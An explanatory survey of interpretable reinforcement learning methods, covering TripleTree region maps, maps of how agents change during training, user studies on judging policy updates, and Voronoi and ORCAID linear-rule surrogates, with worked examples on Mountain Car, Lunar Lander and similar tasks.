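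They chose four versions of these rewards and calculated the best policy for each on a grid of 30 by 30 states. They then recorded 10,000 steps from each policy, in runs of up to 100 steps from random starting points. These agents are much simpler than a neural network, but because their policies were calculated, the researchers could know what a good map should look like.

For each policy, one tree with 200 leaves produced five maps, all with position on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis. The first map colours each box by action. One policy earned 1.5 for hitting the left wall, nothing for hitting the right wall, and a bonus for speed. Its map has an isolated region in which the agent pushes right, towards the wall that earns nothing. The car can no longer avoid that wall from these states, so what looks like a mistake earns the agent a bonus for going faster. For example,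 a car at position 2.5 with a speed of 0.05 would need 50 steps and a distance of about 1.25 to stop, but the wall is only 0.5 away.

Another policy received a penalty of 100 for hitting either wall. Its map has a Z-shaped border between pushing left and pushing right, and the car swings back and forth around the middle of the road. The Z is not convex, and the tree has to assemble it from many boxes.

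The second map shows value, which for the swinging car is high in a central area where the car can still turn back and low everywhere else. Simple physics gives a rough check. A car that passes the middle of the road at a speed above about 0.055 cannot stop before the wall, so high values should not extend beyond that speed.

The third map has an arrow in each box for the average movement, which makes turning points and loops easy to see. The fourth is shaded by how much the movement varies within each box, which shows where the arrows are unreliable. The last shows density, the number of samples in a box divided by its area. The swinging car spends most of its time in a small patch in the middle, so the action map is based on less data elsewhere, although its colours look just as definite.

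Bewley and Lawry measured how well trees with different weights predicted action, value and movement. A tree grown for only one of these always predicted it best. By 200 leaves, an equally weighted tree predicted action and movement almost as well, but the gap was widest at around 50 to 100 leaves, in the small trees that a person might hope to read leaf by leaf. The gap for value was larger, because value often varied within areas where the car always did the same thing. After comparing 21 sets of weights, they gave value 60% and the other two 20% each, which kept the largest of the three errors low, and used these weights for the five maps.

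### Explanations from the edges of a box

TripleTree can also turn the edges of the boxes into written answers to questions. The simplest kind, a factual answer, lists the edges of the box that contains the current state. In one example, the car pushes right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045.

The word "because" is a little misleading here. The tree also splits states by value and movement, so the action need not change at every edge of a box. In the same example, the car apparently keeps pushing right until position 1.48, so its action does not change at 1.32.

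A counterfactual answer avoids this problem by naming a change that would lead to a different action. The program searches every box with the other action and finds the point in each that is closest to the current state. It keeps the points that change the fewest variables and picks the nearest of those, with each variable scaled by its range. Suppose one option raises the speed by 15% of its range, a second moves the car by 20% of the road, and a third does both by 5%. The third is the nearest, at a combined distance of about 7%, but it changes two variables, so the program picks the first. Bewley and Lawry prefer this rule because it gives short sentences. In the road example, the answer is that the car would push left if its speed were 0.045 or more.

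That sentence gives only the near edge of the new box. At an even higher speed, the car might enter a third box and push right again, so the reader also needs the map. The method works for value too. In another example, the value would fall to 0.3 or less if the position were at least 2.64 and the speed at least 0.024.

Temporal answers explain why the action changed between one recorded state and the next. The program looks for a border point such that every state in the rectangle between that point and the new state has the new action. Without this condition, the explanation could be true of a state in which the agent had not yet changed its action. The nearest border may be unsuitable because it may lie in the opposite direction from the car's movement. In the example, the car changed from pushing right to pushing left because its position reached 1.48. (At the speeds in the example, it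 would take at least four steps to get there from position 1.32, so the numbers don't describe two consecutive steps.) Bewley and Lawry have programmed this only for two variables.

The tree can also generate paths that the agent never took in the recording. Given a starting box and a final box, the program finds the most probable chain of boxes between them and bends a line through the chain to follow the arrows. Finding no chain suggests that the agent can't get from one to the other, though the recording may just be too short. The program may also find a chain that the agent can't follow. For example, the agent may have gone from A to B on one occasion and from B to C on another, but through different parts of B, and be unable to go from A to C.

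### Eight variables on a flat page

The harder test was Lunar Lander, a game where the agent lands a spacecraft between two flags. (Qian and colleagues fitted surrogates to agents for another version of it.) The state has eight variables: horizontal and vertical position, speed in each direction, tilt, rate of rotation, and whether each of the two legs is touching the ground. The agent controls a main engine, which slows the fall, and a side engine. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, with smaller rewards and penalties along the way. Bewley and Lawry took the highest-scoring agent from a public collection of trained agents. They recorded 100,000 observations and grew a tree with up to 1,000 leaves, giving equal weight to action, value and movement. They then chose the 450-leaf version based on how well it predicted unseen data. Its errors were still well above zero, especially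 for movement.

A box with eight dimensions cannot be drawn on a page. The first solution is to project all the boxes onto two chosen variables. Many boxes then overlap at each point, so the program averages them, weighting each box by its estimated number of samples at that point. The estimate assumes that samples are spread evenly through each box. If one box contributes 100 samples with the main engine at 1 (full) and another contributes 300 with the engine at −1 (off), the map shows −0.5, a setting the agent uses in neither box. In this game the main engine is off at any setting below zero, so the map also hides the 100 samples at full power.

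Opposite actions can cancel out in an average. If the side engine fires to the left in half of the samples and equally hard to the right in the other half, the average is zero, the same as for an engine that never fires. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes this problem for prediction models in general. The lander maps seem to include an example. The side engine shows only weak patterns on a map of horizontal against vertical position, but a map of tilt against rotation shows clearly that it fires to keep the lander upright. Someone who saw only the map of positions might conclude that the agent barely uses the side engine.

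Averaging can also make one variable appear responsible for the effect of another. The projection shows that the main engine fires less at greater heights, but the cause could be height itself or something that tends to vary with it, such as how fast the lander is falling. A second projection, of height against vertical speed, suggests that both matter, because the engine's behaviour changes abruptly at a height of about 1 and also where the lander stops rising and begins to fall.

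(Bewley and Lawry call their projections partial dependence plots, but the two are not quite the same. An ordinary partial dependence plot combines each plotted value with every recorded value of the hidden variables, however unlikely. A plot of walking speed against height would include people two metres tall who weigh less than 50 kg. TripleTree mostly avoids such cases because it estimates how many samples lie above each point.)

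The alternative is slicing, in which the user fixes the six hidden variables and draws the boxes that the slice cuts through. Nothing is averaged, so each colour is exactly what the tree predicts for those states. Slices suit counterfactuals because a reader can see the nearest border and whether the new action continues beyond it. But with ten settings for each of the four hidden measurements and two for each leg, there are 40,000 slices for one pair of axes. A pattern in one slice may not appear in the next, and some slices show combinations that never occur in flight, such as a leg on the ground at a great height. Bewley and Lawry point out that a user can also compromise by letting the hidden variables vary within a narrow range and averaging only over that range.

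### The lander that preferred one side

The maps showed that the agent treated left and right differently, although the game is symmetric and a perfect agent would treat them alike. Its value was higher when it approached the landing zone from the left, and the arrows showed a straighter route on that side. At a height of about 1, the side engine tended to fire to the left, which may explain why the approaches from the right were wider.

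In simulated paths, the lander sometimes missed the landing zone when it approached from the right and had to shuffle along the ground to reach it, which accounted for much of the lost value. It also recovered smoothly from a tilt to the left, but after a tilt to the right it tended to swing past upright before settling. Engineers recognise this overshoot as a sign of a badly tuned controller.

This is the most useful result in the paper, because the agent's score did not reveal the problem. It also shows the advantage of mapping value and movement as well as action. A map of the engines alone would have shown a difference between left and right, but not that the difference reduced the agent's reward.

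The asymmetry in the value map is better supported than the asymmetry in the simulated paths. The value map averages rewards that the agent received, while the simulated paths come from the tree, which predicted movement less well than action or value. Anyone who has the agent could easily test for asymmetry directly by starting the lander from pairs of mirrored positions and comparing the results. Bewley and Lawry do not report such a test.

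The TripleTree paper also did not test its tree by having it fly the lander. Qian and colleagues did this with trees in their version of the game, and the best one earned only 81.8% of the original agent's reward.

### A pole, a cart and diagonal borders

A more recent map uses slicing on another standard task, in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on top. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, trained a neural network on this task and fitted a tree to it with at most seven questions on any path. Their map plots the pole's angle against its angular speed with the cart standing still in the centre of the track, so it does not show whether the tree acts differently when the cart is moving or near one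 end.

The borders on this map run diagonally. A pole that leans to the right but is already swinging back needs less of a push than one that is still falling, so the correct action depends on angle and angular speed together. An ordinary tree cuts parallel to the axes, so it can only approximate a diagonal border with a staircase of small boxes. Al-Tamari and Kadour added a variable they call pole urgency, which is the angle plus a constant times the angular speed. One cut on this variable makes a diagonal line on the map. If the constant were 0.5, a pole leaning 0.1 radians to the right and swinging back at 0.2 radians per second would have an urgency of zero.

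This makes the tree smaller, but someone has to know the physics well enough to invent the variable. The diagonal on the map is therefore partly a result of what the researchers put in. (Methods such as *ORCAID* find slanted cuts automatically.)

The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, as the network had, but it moved the cart differently. The network varied its force smoothly. The tree applies one fixed force for each leaf, so it kept switching direction and the pole rocked from side to side. (Al-Tamari and Kadour report swings of about 0.5 radians each way, but a run fails at 0.2095, so one of these figures must be wrong.) The sharp borders on the map therefore describe the tree, not the network. A reader who used the map to predict the network would expect a sudden jump in force at a border where the network might change its force only gradually.

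### Testing the tree without testing readers

Bewley and Lawry measured how well the tree predicts the agent, but they didn't test the maps on other people. They found the lander's lopsided habits themselves, and they already knew the method and chose which variables to plot. Someone new to the maps might miss what they found or see patterns that aren't there. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, develops the method further and lists thorough evaluations with users in real settings among the work still to do.

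Researchers often count leaves instead of running such tests. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves as a proxy for readability, but acknowledges that only controlled studies with users can show whether pruning helps. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites studies in which people understood trees more easily than equations, as well as the argument that a very deep tree can be harder to grasp as a whole than a small neural network. A tree with 450 leaves must have at least one path with nine or more questions, and nobody could keep all 450 paths in mind.

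The number of leaves is probably a better measure of readability for a printed tree than for a map. A reader of the road map doesn't follow paths through the tree, and its 200 boxes in two colours merge into a few large shapes, such as the island and the Z. More boxes could even make the map easier to read if they smoothed a jagged border. The lander's 450 boxes don't merge so neatly, because their shapes change with every choice of axes and the reader has to combine several maps. A study could compare the two cases by asking people to predict the agent's next action, first from one complete map and then from a set of projections.

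## Maps of how an agent's behaviour changed during training

The TripleTree maps described a lander after it had finished training, so they showed that it handled left and right differently but not when that difference developed. Similarly, a map of a newly retrained agent doesn't show a developer how it differs from the previous version.

Drawing a separate map for each version doesn't solve this, because each map has its own borders. If one heater map has a border at 20.8 °C and the next has it at 21.3 °C, the agent may have changed, or the tree's cut may have shifted slightly because the recording was different. It is also impossible to compare how often two versions visit region 7 if region 7 covers different states on each map.

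*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes the same difficulty with video clips that summarise an agent's behaviour. If two agents act alike in the states that matter most, clips of those states look alike, even if the agents differ greatly elsewhere. If the clips show each agent in different situations, viewers can't tell what one agent would have done in the other's situations.

In *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022) use one set of regions for all of training and place the borders where they best reveal changes in behaviour. They then divide training into time windows and compare how the agent moved between the regions in each.

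### Choosing regions that tell the stages apart

The method needs only a recording of training in which each entry contains a state, the state that followed, and the number of the episode (one attempt at the task). Bewley and colleagues let the agent update its policy only at the end of an episode, so the agent follows a single policy throughout each episode.

For any proposed set of regions, the program counts how often the agent went from each region to each other region or stayed in the same region. The end of an episode counts as a move to an extra region. Dividing these counts by their total gives the probability of each kind of move at each stage of training.

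Good regions make these probabilities differ as much as possible between stages. Imagine someone who sees a single move and has to guess which stage it came from. The easier the regions make this guess, the better they are. The program measures this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

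measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = H(the average of the stages' probabilities) − (the average of the stages' entropies).

Both averages can give some stages more weight than others. Bewley and colleagues weighted each episode by its number of recorded moves, so longer episodes counted for more.

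For example, suppose that a cut divides a maze into a lower and an upper part, and that the agent crosses between them too rarely to matter. Early in training, 90% of its moves are within the lower part and 10% within the upper part. Late in training, the figures are 10% and 90%. If the two stages have equal weight, their average is 50% and 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each stage on its own has an entropy of

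−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits,

so the divergence is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. This is how much one move reveals, on average, about the stage it came from. A move in the lower part, for instance, raises the probability of the early stage from 50% to 90%. The divergence would be 0 if the two stages had identical probabilities and 1 bit if they had no moves in common. If the agent always spent half its time on the left and half on the right, a cut between left and right would score 0, and the program would prefer the cut between lower and upper.

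Like TripleTree, the program starts with one region that covers the whole state space and cuts it into boxes, but it always chooses the cut that raises the divergence most. An extra cut never lowers the divergence, so without a limit the program could continue until every state had its own region. Bewley and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed penalty for each extra region, and the program stops when no cut raises the divergence by more than the penalty.

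The program then keeps the regions fixed and divides training into windows in the same way. It starts with one window covering all the episodes, makes the split that most increases the divergence between windows, and repeats this until no split increases the divergence by more than a second penalty. It uses windows because a single episode contains too little data. In the maze described below, an episode has at most 200 moves, but 12 regions allow 144 kinds of move, not counting the ends of episodes.

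The number of windows depends on the penalty, so a map with ten windows does not show that the agent learned in ten natural stages. A smaller penalty could produce 15 windows from the same recording.

### Learning to cross a maze

In the first experiment, the agent moves a marker around a square maze with sides of length 10. Horizontal walls at heights 3 and 7 block the direct route. Reaching the goal in the top right corner earns 100 points, and entering a zone just below the goal loses 100. The agent trained for 750 episodes. With a penalty of 0.05 for each extra region and 0.01 for each extra window, the program produced 12 regions and 10 windows.

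The mapping method made its first cut at a height of exactly 3 and its third at exactly 7, although it was given no information about the walls. Bewley and colleagues conclude that much of the change during training was in the agent's ability to get past each wall. Another region covers the point on the upper wall where the agent had to learn to turn sharply right.

However, the program might have placed cuts at the walls even if the agent had learned nothing. It treated each of the 750 episodes as a separate stage when choosing the regions. The episodes apparently began in different places, and a wall tends to keep an agent on the side where it started, so episodes with the same policy could look different. The method allows neighbouring episodes to be grouped before the regions are chosen, which would reduce this effect.

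The first of several plots by Bewley and colleagues shows the average reward during training, with the windows marked. Many window borders coincide with jumps or turns in the reward. This is encouraging because the program did not use the rewards to choose the borders.

Two diagrams then show the moves between regions in windows 3 and 10, with darker arrows for more common moves. The later diagram has fewer arrows and is less symmetrical, which suggests the agent had stopped wandering and was heading for the goal. Moves into corners and dead ends had become rarer. By window 10, the agent no longer entered the bottom left corner and was there only if it had started there.

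A bar chart shows how much time the agent spent in each region in each of the ten windows. The agent spread its time fairly evenly at first and later spent more of it in a region beyond the upper wall. The chart also shows two periods when the agent kept getting stuck in the bottom left corner, which a map of the finished agent would not show.

The last chart shows where the agent went next from the region with the sharp turn. Going past the wall gradually became the most common move, but in window 6 the agent often got stuck below the wall. This chart is better evidence of a change in policy than the chart of visits, because an agent can visit a region more often just by learning to get there, without behaving any differently once inside.

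### Six windows for a lander

In the second experiment, a Lunar Lander agent took random actions for 250 episodes and then learned for another 250. The random half tests the method, because behaviour doesn't change there and the program should find no window borders. The program passed, placing all five borders after learning began and before the reward settled at about 150. The first window contains all the random episodes as well as the start of learning, so differences between it and later windows partly reflect the switch from random actions.

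The program again produced 12 regions. Eight of the 11 cuts were on horizontal position or speed, probably because vertical movement depends mostly on gravity and changed less during training. The researchers gave these eight-dimensional boxes verbal labels, such as low and central on the left, to make them easier to follow, so the clarity of the plots depends on the clarity of the labels.

The diagrams of moves show that the lander's behaviour changed in a more complicated way than a rising reward would suggest. On the left side, the lander first drifted outwards while tilting too far, and then drifted more slowly. For a short period it almost stopped approaching from the left, before settling on a curved approach that ended in a landing. For each window, the program also picks out the most typical episode, the one whose moves were most probable on average given that window's figures. Watching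 a recording of that episode is a good way to check whether the diagram gives the right impression.

The same figures can show which stage of training a particular run resembles. In one early episode, a move at step 48 ruled out windows 3, 4 and 5 because the agent never made that move in those windows. The lander crashed at step 66 in a region where no episode ended in window 6, which ruled out that window too. Of the two remaining windows, the correct one was more probable.

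"Ruled out" is too strong, though, because a move can be missing from a window by chance. The shortest window the program allowed was 15 episodes, and a move that occurs in one episode in 20 has a 46% chance of not appearing in any of them.

### What these regions leave out

Regions chosen to contrast stages of training may describe any single policy poorly, because one region can combine states in which the agent behaves differently if its behaviour in each state never changed. Suppose that throughout training, an agent always goes from the left half of a region to region A and from the right half to region B. If it starts from each half equally often, the map gives A and B a probability of 50% each, so someone using it to predict the next region would be right half of the time. Splitting the region down the middle would make every prediction correct, but it would not help distinguish early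 training from late training, so the program would not favour the split.

This could matter for the lander. Bewley and Lawry's maps of a different lander showed that the main engine's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain height. If an agent acted that way from the start of training, a map of how its behaviour changed during training might have no border at that height.

The maps also leave out the agent's actions, because the recording contains only states. Two versions of the agent that take different actions but move in the same way look identical. Bewley and colleagues suggest adding actions and rewards to the state. For now, anyone who wants to predict the agent's next action also needs another map.

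### Showing people what changed

Bewley and colleagues did not test their plots with users. The closest evidence comes from experiments with video clips that were also selected by looking for differences between agents.

Amitai and Amir run two agents in parallel. One plays, and in each state the program checks which action the other would choose. When they disagree, the second agent follows its own choices for a few steps and then returns to the state where they disagreed. Viewers see both paths on the same screen for the disagreements whose outcomes differed most, according to the agents' own value estimates.

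In a test with 74 people, those who saw these clips were significantly better at picking the stronger of two agents in the game Frogger than those who saw separate highlights of each agent. This was true for all three pairs of agents. Some people who saw the separate highlights thought the best agent was indecisive, possibly because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

In a second test, 45 people judged which of two driving agents gave more weight to, for example, speed or distance from other cars. The results were mixed. The disagreement clips had their clearest advantage largely because the separate highlights of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

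*Assessing Policy Updates* studied revisions of a single agent. Participants watched an agent move around a grid, where it earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for touching lava and 0.1 for every step. Five times, they corrected the agent's mistakes and the program then offered a replacement, choosing from a small collection of trained agents the one that agreed best with their corrections. The researchers told participants that the replacement could be better or worse.

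Three groups saw the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw the agents on the board where participants had given their corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. A fourth group only received a notice of the update, which took effect automatically. The analysis covered 280 people.

The correct choice was the agent with the higher average score over 18 boards. In the group with automatic updates, accepting every update would have been correct 65% of the time. The group that saw the largest differences chose correctly more often than any other group.

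Showing people the largest difference helped mostly with harmful updates. People who saw it correctly rejected 72.7% of these updates, while people who saw the original board rejected 42.0%. The original board probably makes an update look too good, because the program chose the new agent to match corrections made there. It was more useful for judging how well the agent performed on that same board, where people who saw it recognised 89.8% of improvements, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the largest difference.

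The statistical tests seem to have treated every choice as independent, although each person made several. This makes the results look more certain than they are, but the gap for harmful updates is large.

A bigger difficulty is that the program needs the correct scoring rule to find the board with the largest difference. If it has that rule and can run both agents on many boards, it could just tell the user which one scores higher. The clips would be most useful when nobody can write down exactly what the user wants, but the experiment did not test that case. The largest difference can also be misleading. If a new agent gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 points on an 18th, it scores 0.39 points higher on average, but the user sees only the loss.

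After the five rounds, participants could earn a bonus by playing one more game themselves or letting their agent play. Those who had seen the largest differences ended up with agents that scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the group with automatic updates. They also let the agent play more often than the random-board group did, but did not differ significantly from the other two groups. The largest-differences group was the only one in which people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves.

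## Regions that each carry a simple linear rule

Each box in a TripleTree map gives one typical action. This suits an agent that chooses among a few options, such as off, half power and full power. Many agents can choose any value in a range, and their action may change gradually from one state to the next. A map with one action per region can only approximate a gradual change in steps, using many small regions.

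Suppose that a heater can run at any power from 0 to 100%. The agent adds 10 percentage points for each degree the room is below 21 °C and 2.5 points for each degree the outside air is below 10 °C. The map covers rooms from 16 to 21 °C and outdoor temperatures from −10 to 10 °C. If every box has one fixed power and no box may be wrong by more than 5 points, the map needs at least 100 boxes. One formula covers the same area exactly:

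power = 235 − 10 × indoor temperature − 2.5 × outdoor temperature.

This is a linear rule, a constant plus a weighted sum of the variables. A map with a linear rule in each region can have far fewer regions than the box map, but it is harder to read. To predict the heater's power at 19 °C indoors and 5 °C outdoors, the reader has to calculate 235 − 190 − 12.5 = 32.5%, whereas on the box map they only have to find a colour. However, the weights also show how sensitive the action is to each variable. If the room is one degree warmer, the heater's power is 10 percentage points lower, whatever the starting temperature.

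Fixed actions can also make a surrogate behave unlike the agent, as when the pole-balancing tree kept switching direction. Al-Tamari and Kadour point out that rapid switching wears out real machinery.

*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes trees in which the designer sets how many variables each leaf's rule may use, from none (a fixed action) to all of them.

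### Regions around reference points

*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) divides the state space with a Voronoi partition, which assigns every state to the nearest of a set of reference points, called codewords. Each codeword is itself a state and has its own linear rule. The eight-region map of video-game agents also assigned each state to its nearest reference point, but those were points on a two-dimensional plot.

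For example, two codewords might be at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.6), with a state at (0.45, 0.5). The program measures distance by adding up the differences along each axis, so the state is 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 from the first codeword and 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45 from the second. The state therefore belongs to the second codeword's region, and the surrogate uses that region's rule. Straight-line distance gives the same region here (0.39 against 0.36), though the two measures can disagree near a border.

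The program finds the codewords itself. It starts with a single region that has an arbitrary rule and uses the first observed state as its codeword. In each round, the agent plays one episode and the program sorts the recorded states into their regions. It then adjusts each region's rule to reduce the squared difference between the rule's actions and the agent's.

Every 20 or 50 rounds, depending on the task, the program looks for regions to split. It goes through the latest episode in order, keeping a running average of the squared error while the agent stays in one region. If the average exceeds a limit at a state far enough from the region's codeword, that state becomes a new codeword with its own rule. Every 100 rounds, the program also compares the rules of neighbouring regions. If every weight in one rule is close to the matching weight in the other, the program merges the regions by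 deleting one codeword. For the last fifth of the rounds, the regions stay fixed and only the rules change.

The error limit was very strict. In the navigation task described next, a rule exceeded the limit of 0.0001 if its actions were typically off by more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Few linear rules will match a neural network that closely over a large area, so the number of regions probably depends as much on the minimum distance for a new codeword as on how hard the agent is to imitate.

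The navigation task, SimpleGoal, uses the square with a pit from earlier. Its sides have length 1, the goal is in the bottom left corner, and the pit is in the middle, from 0.4 to 0.6 on each axis. At each step, the agent moves up to 0.1 along each axis and earns 10 times the distance by which it gets closer to the goal. It earns another 10 for reaching the goal and loses 10 for falling into the pit.

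The best partition had 13 regions. One has its codeword at (0.583, 0.303), just below the pit, and these rules for moving sideways and up or down:

sideways = −0.290x − 0.470y − 0.855

up or down = 0.103x − 3.580y + 0.991.

At (0.55, 0.30), the rule gives a horizontal action of −1.16, which the task caps at −1, and a vertical action of −0.03, so the agent moves left at full speed and hardly changes height. The large weight on y makes the agent move down when it is above about 0.29 and up when it is below. This steers it along a lane under the pit, which a single fixed action for the region could not do.

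Readers can also use the rules to find a failure without running anything. The region with its codeword at (0.425, 0.568) includes the state (0.5, 0.65), just above the pit. At that state, the region's rules give −0.06 sideways and −1.47 vertically, which is capped at −1. This moves the agent down to a height of 0.55, inside the pit.

Such failures account for most of the reward the surrogates lost. Deproost and colleagues fitted 85 surrogates to the same agent and ran each 1,000 times. The surrogates' median return was 15.4, compared with 17.0 for the agent, but their average was only 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the agent. About 13% of the runs were outliers, with an average return of −8.0.

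They also tested the method on Mountain Car, in which a car has to back up the left slope of a valley to gain enough momentum to climb the hill on the right. The state is the car's position and speed, and the action is a force between −1 and 1. The reward is 100 for reaching the top, minus 0.1 times the square of the force at each step. The 40 surrogates averaged 93.53 and the agent 93.48. The worst run scored 71, so the car always reached the top.

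The Mountain Car map has 32 regions. Their codewords form a spiral, and all are states from the agent's own runs. The rules are therefore best supported along the car's usual route, and a prediction far from the spiral uses a rule fitted to other states.

### Adding regions where the critic predicts low value

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, called the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the value of taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. In their 2026 version, Deproost and colleagues use the agent's critic to decide where to add regions.

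The new program works from a recording of 100 episodes. It first fits a linear rule in each region. It then takes the region's states that are far enough from the codeword and uses the critic to estimate the value of the rule's action in each. It keeps the states with the lowest values (50% to 80% of them, depending on the task) and sorts them into clusters. It chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which measures how well separated they are. The centres of the clusters become new codewords, up to a set limit, and the program starts again.

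For comparison, they also ran a version that chooses new codewords at random. The table shows averages over 20 runs of each.

| Task | Agent's return | Return with critic | Regions with critic | Return with random choice | Regions with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
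| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The critic version got about as much reward as the random version on the first three tasks and more on the walker, and it used far fewer regions on all four. However, it also clusters the states before adding codewords, so the critic may not be the reason it needs fewer regions. A fairer comparison would rank states by imitation error instead of value and keep everything else the same.

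The number of regions also depends heavily on the minimum distance from a codeword. On SimpleGoal, a distance of 0.3 produced a map with nine regions, and 0.6 produced one with three. Arrows on both maps show the direction and length of the next step at each point. In the map with nine regions, some borders lie close to places where the original agent changes direction suddenly, especially near the goal. In the map with three, all the regions meet at a point inside the pit. The agent goes anticlockwise around the pit in the two upper regions and clockwise in the lower one. The map with three regions is much easier to remember, and it probably shows what most readers need to know, which is that the agent goes around the pit on whichever side it starts.

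A run on Mountain Car also produced three regions, with these rules (rounded) for a car at position x with speed v:

| Region | Codeword (position, speed) | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Left | (−0.88, 0.002) | 30.0v − 8.97x − 6.66 |
| Middle | (−0.573, 0) | 39.9v − 1.85x − 1.57 |
| Right | (−0.175, 0.044) | 1 |

With some arithmetic, a reader can turn this into a description of how the car behaves. On the right, the car always pushes right at full force. At the middle codeword, it pushes left unless it is already moving right at more than about 0.013. On the left, a car at rest pushes left until its position is about −0.74, and pushes right if it is any further left. Together, the rules describe a car that backs up the left-hand slope and then drives right towards the top.

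Deproost and colleagues suggest that the weights in such rules indicate how important each variable is, but this is only true if the variables have similar ranges. In the middle rule, the weight on speed is about 22 times the weight on position, but speed covers a range of only 0.14 and position covers 1.8. Over its full range, speed changes the force by 5.6, while position changes it by 3.3.

The units also affect the borders. The three regions lie side by side along the track, but this may reflect the units rather than the agent. The minimum distance in this run was 0.3, and in raw units two states at the same position are at most 0.14 apart. If the program measures distance in raw units, as the listed codewords suggest, it could hardly have divided the map by speed.

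### Whether low value means poor imitation

The critic is meant to show how much worse the rule's actions are than the agent's, but the program ranks states only by the value of the rule's action. That value can be low because the rule chose a bad action or because the state offers little reward whatever the agent does.

SimpleGoal illustrates the difference. The agent earns reward as it moves toward the goal, so it has more reward left to earn from a distant state than from a nearby one. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, rough values for three states might be as follows.

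| State | Value of the agent's action | Value of the rule's action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the pit, and the rule steps into it | 17 | −10 | 27 |
| Near the goal, and the rule copies the agent | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| In the far corner, and the rule moves the wrong way | 22 | 21 | 1 |

The program would correctly rank the state next to the pit first. But it would rank the state near the goal second, although the rule there is perfect, and the far corner last, although the rule there makes a mistake. This could also explain why the borders near the goal seemed to fit so well. The agent may really turn sharply there, or the program may have put regions there because the values are low.

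Subtracting the two values would solve this. Al-Tamari and Kadour describe VIPER, an older method for fitting trees to agents, which penalises a tree in each state by

the critic's value for the best action − its value for the tree's action.

This is zero whenever the tree chooses the best action, however bad the state is. Finding the best action is difficult when the agent can choose any value in a range, but the program could use the agent's recorded action instead. The critic may still be wrong about actions the agent rarely took.

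Deproost and colleagues also interpret crowded codewords as a sign of complex behaviour. On their map of Lunar Lander, the cells are small and numerous near the ground and around the height where every flight begins. But the program adds regions where values are low, so crowding alone doesn't show that the behaviour there is hard to imitate, though landing probably requires more delicate control.

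Both papers acknowledge that Voronoi borders are hard to read. A codeword describes a typical state in its region but not where the region ends, which depends on all the neighbouring codewords. For the lander, with about 56 regions and eight variables, someone working by hand would have to calculate about 56 distances, each from eight differences, before applying a rule. Deproost and colleagues suggest using borders parallel to the axes in a future version, as trees do.

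### Slanted cuts and merged regions

*ORCAID* combines linear rules with a tree, so each region has explicit borders. Each cut compares a weighted sum of variables with a threshold, which makes a slanted line on a map with two axes. Slanted cuts alone would reduce the heater map from 100 boxes to 10 diagonal strips, each with a fixed power. Adding a linear rule would reduce them to a single region.

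ORCAID first records the states the agent visits and groups similar ones into clusters. It then samples equally from all the clusters, adds random noise to the sampled states, and records the agent's action in each new state. Rare situations therefore get as many samples as common ones, whereas TripleTree gives the most detail about the states the agent visits most often.

To choose a cut, the program draws many slanted borders through randomly chosen states. It fits a linear rule on each side of every border and averages the two squared errors, weighted by the number of samples. If 300 samples on one side have an error of 0.02 and 100 on the other have an error of 0.06, the cut's score is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.03. The program keeps the border with the lowest score and, if the error is still too high, searches for small improvements. On the heater map, ORCAID would stop immediately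 because one linear rule already fits, while an ordinary tree would keep cutting because the power varies within the map.

The program then simplifies the result by dropping variables that make little difference to a rule and merging neighbouring regions if a single rule fits both nearly as well as separate rules do. It can merge regions from different branches of the tree. A merged region may not have the convex shape that, according to the theory behind TripleTree, makes a region easy to think of as one thing.

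Finally, the program runs the surrogate in the task and records what the agent would have done in each state the surrogate reaches. It adds the states where their actions differ greatly to its data and fits the rules again. This helps because small errors can lead a surrogate into states that the agent never reaches. For a simulated swimming robot, leaving out this step reduced the surrogate's reward from 90% of the agent's to 72%. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, which fitted about 40,000 small surrogates, also found that learning only from the agent's own runs worked less well. The Voronoi programs learn only from the agent's runs, which may be one reason the walker did so badly.

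For Mountain Car, ORCAID produced two rules. They use x for position and v for speed, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- If any of three conditions is true, force = 0.8x + 0.4.
- If none of them is true, force = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

The formula 0.8x + 0.4 is always positive on this scale, and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 is always negative, so a reader who only wants to know which way the car will push can ignore both formulas and check the conditions.

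*ORCAID* measures the size of such a model by adding three counts. The conditions contain 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 coefficients. The two rules each refer to all three conditions, which gives 6 references. The formulas contain 2 + 3 = 5 numbers. The size is therefore 5 + 6 + 5 = 16.

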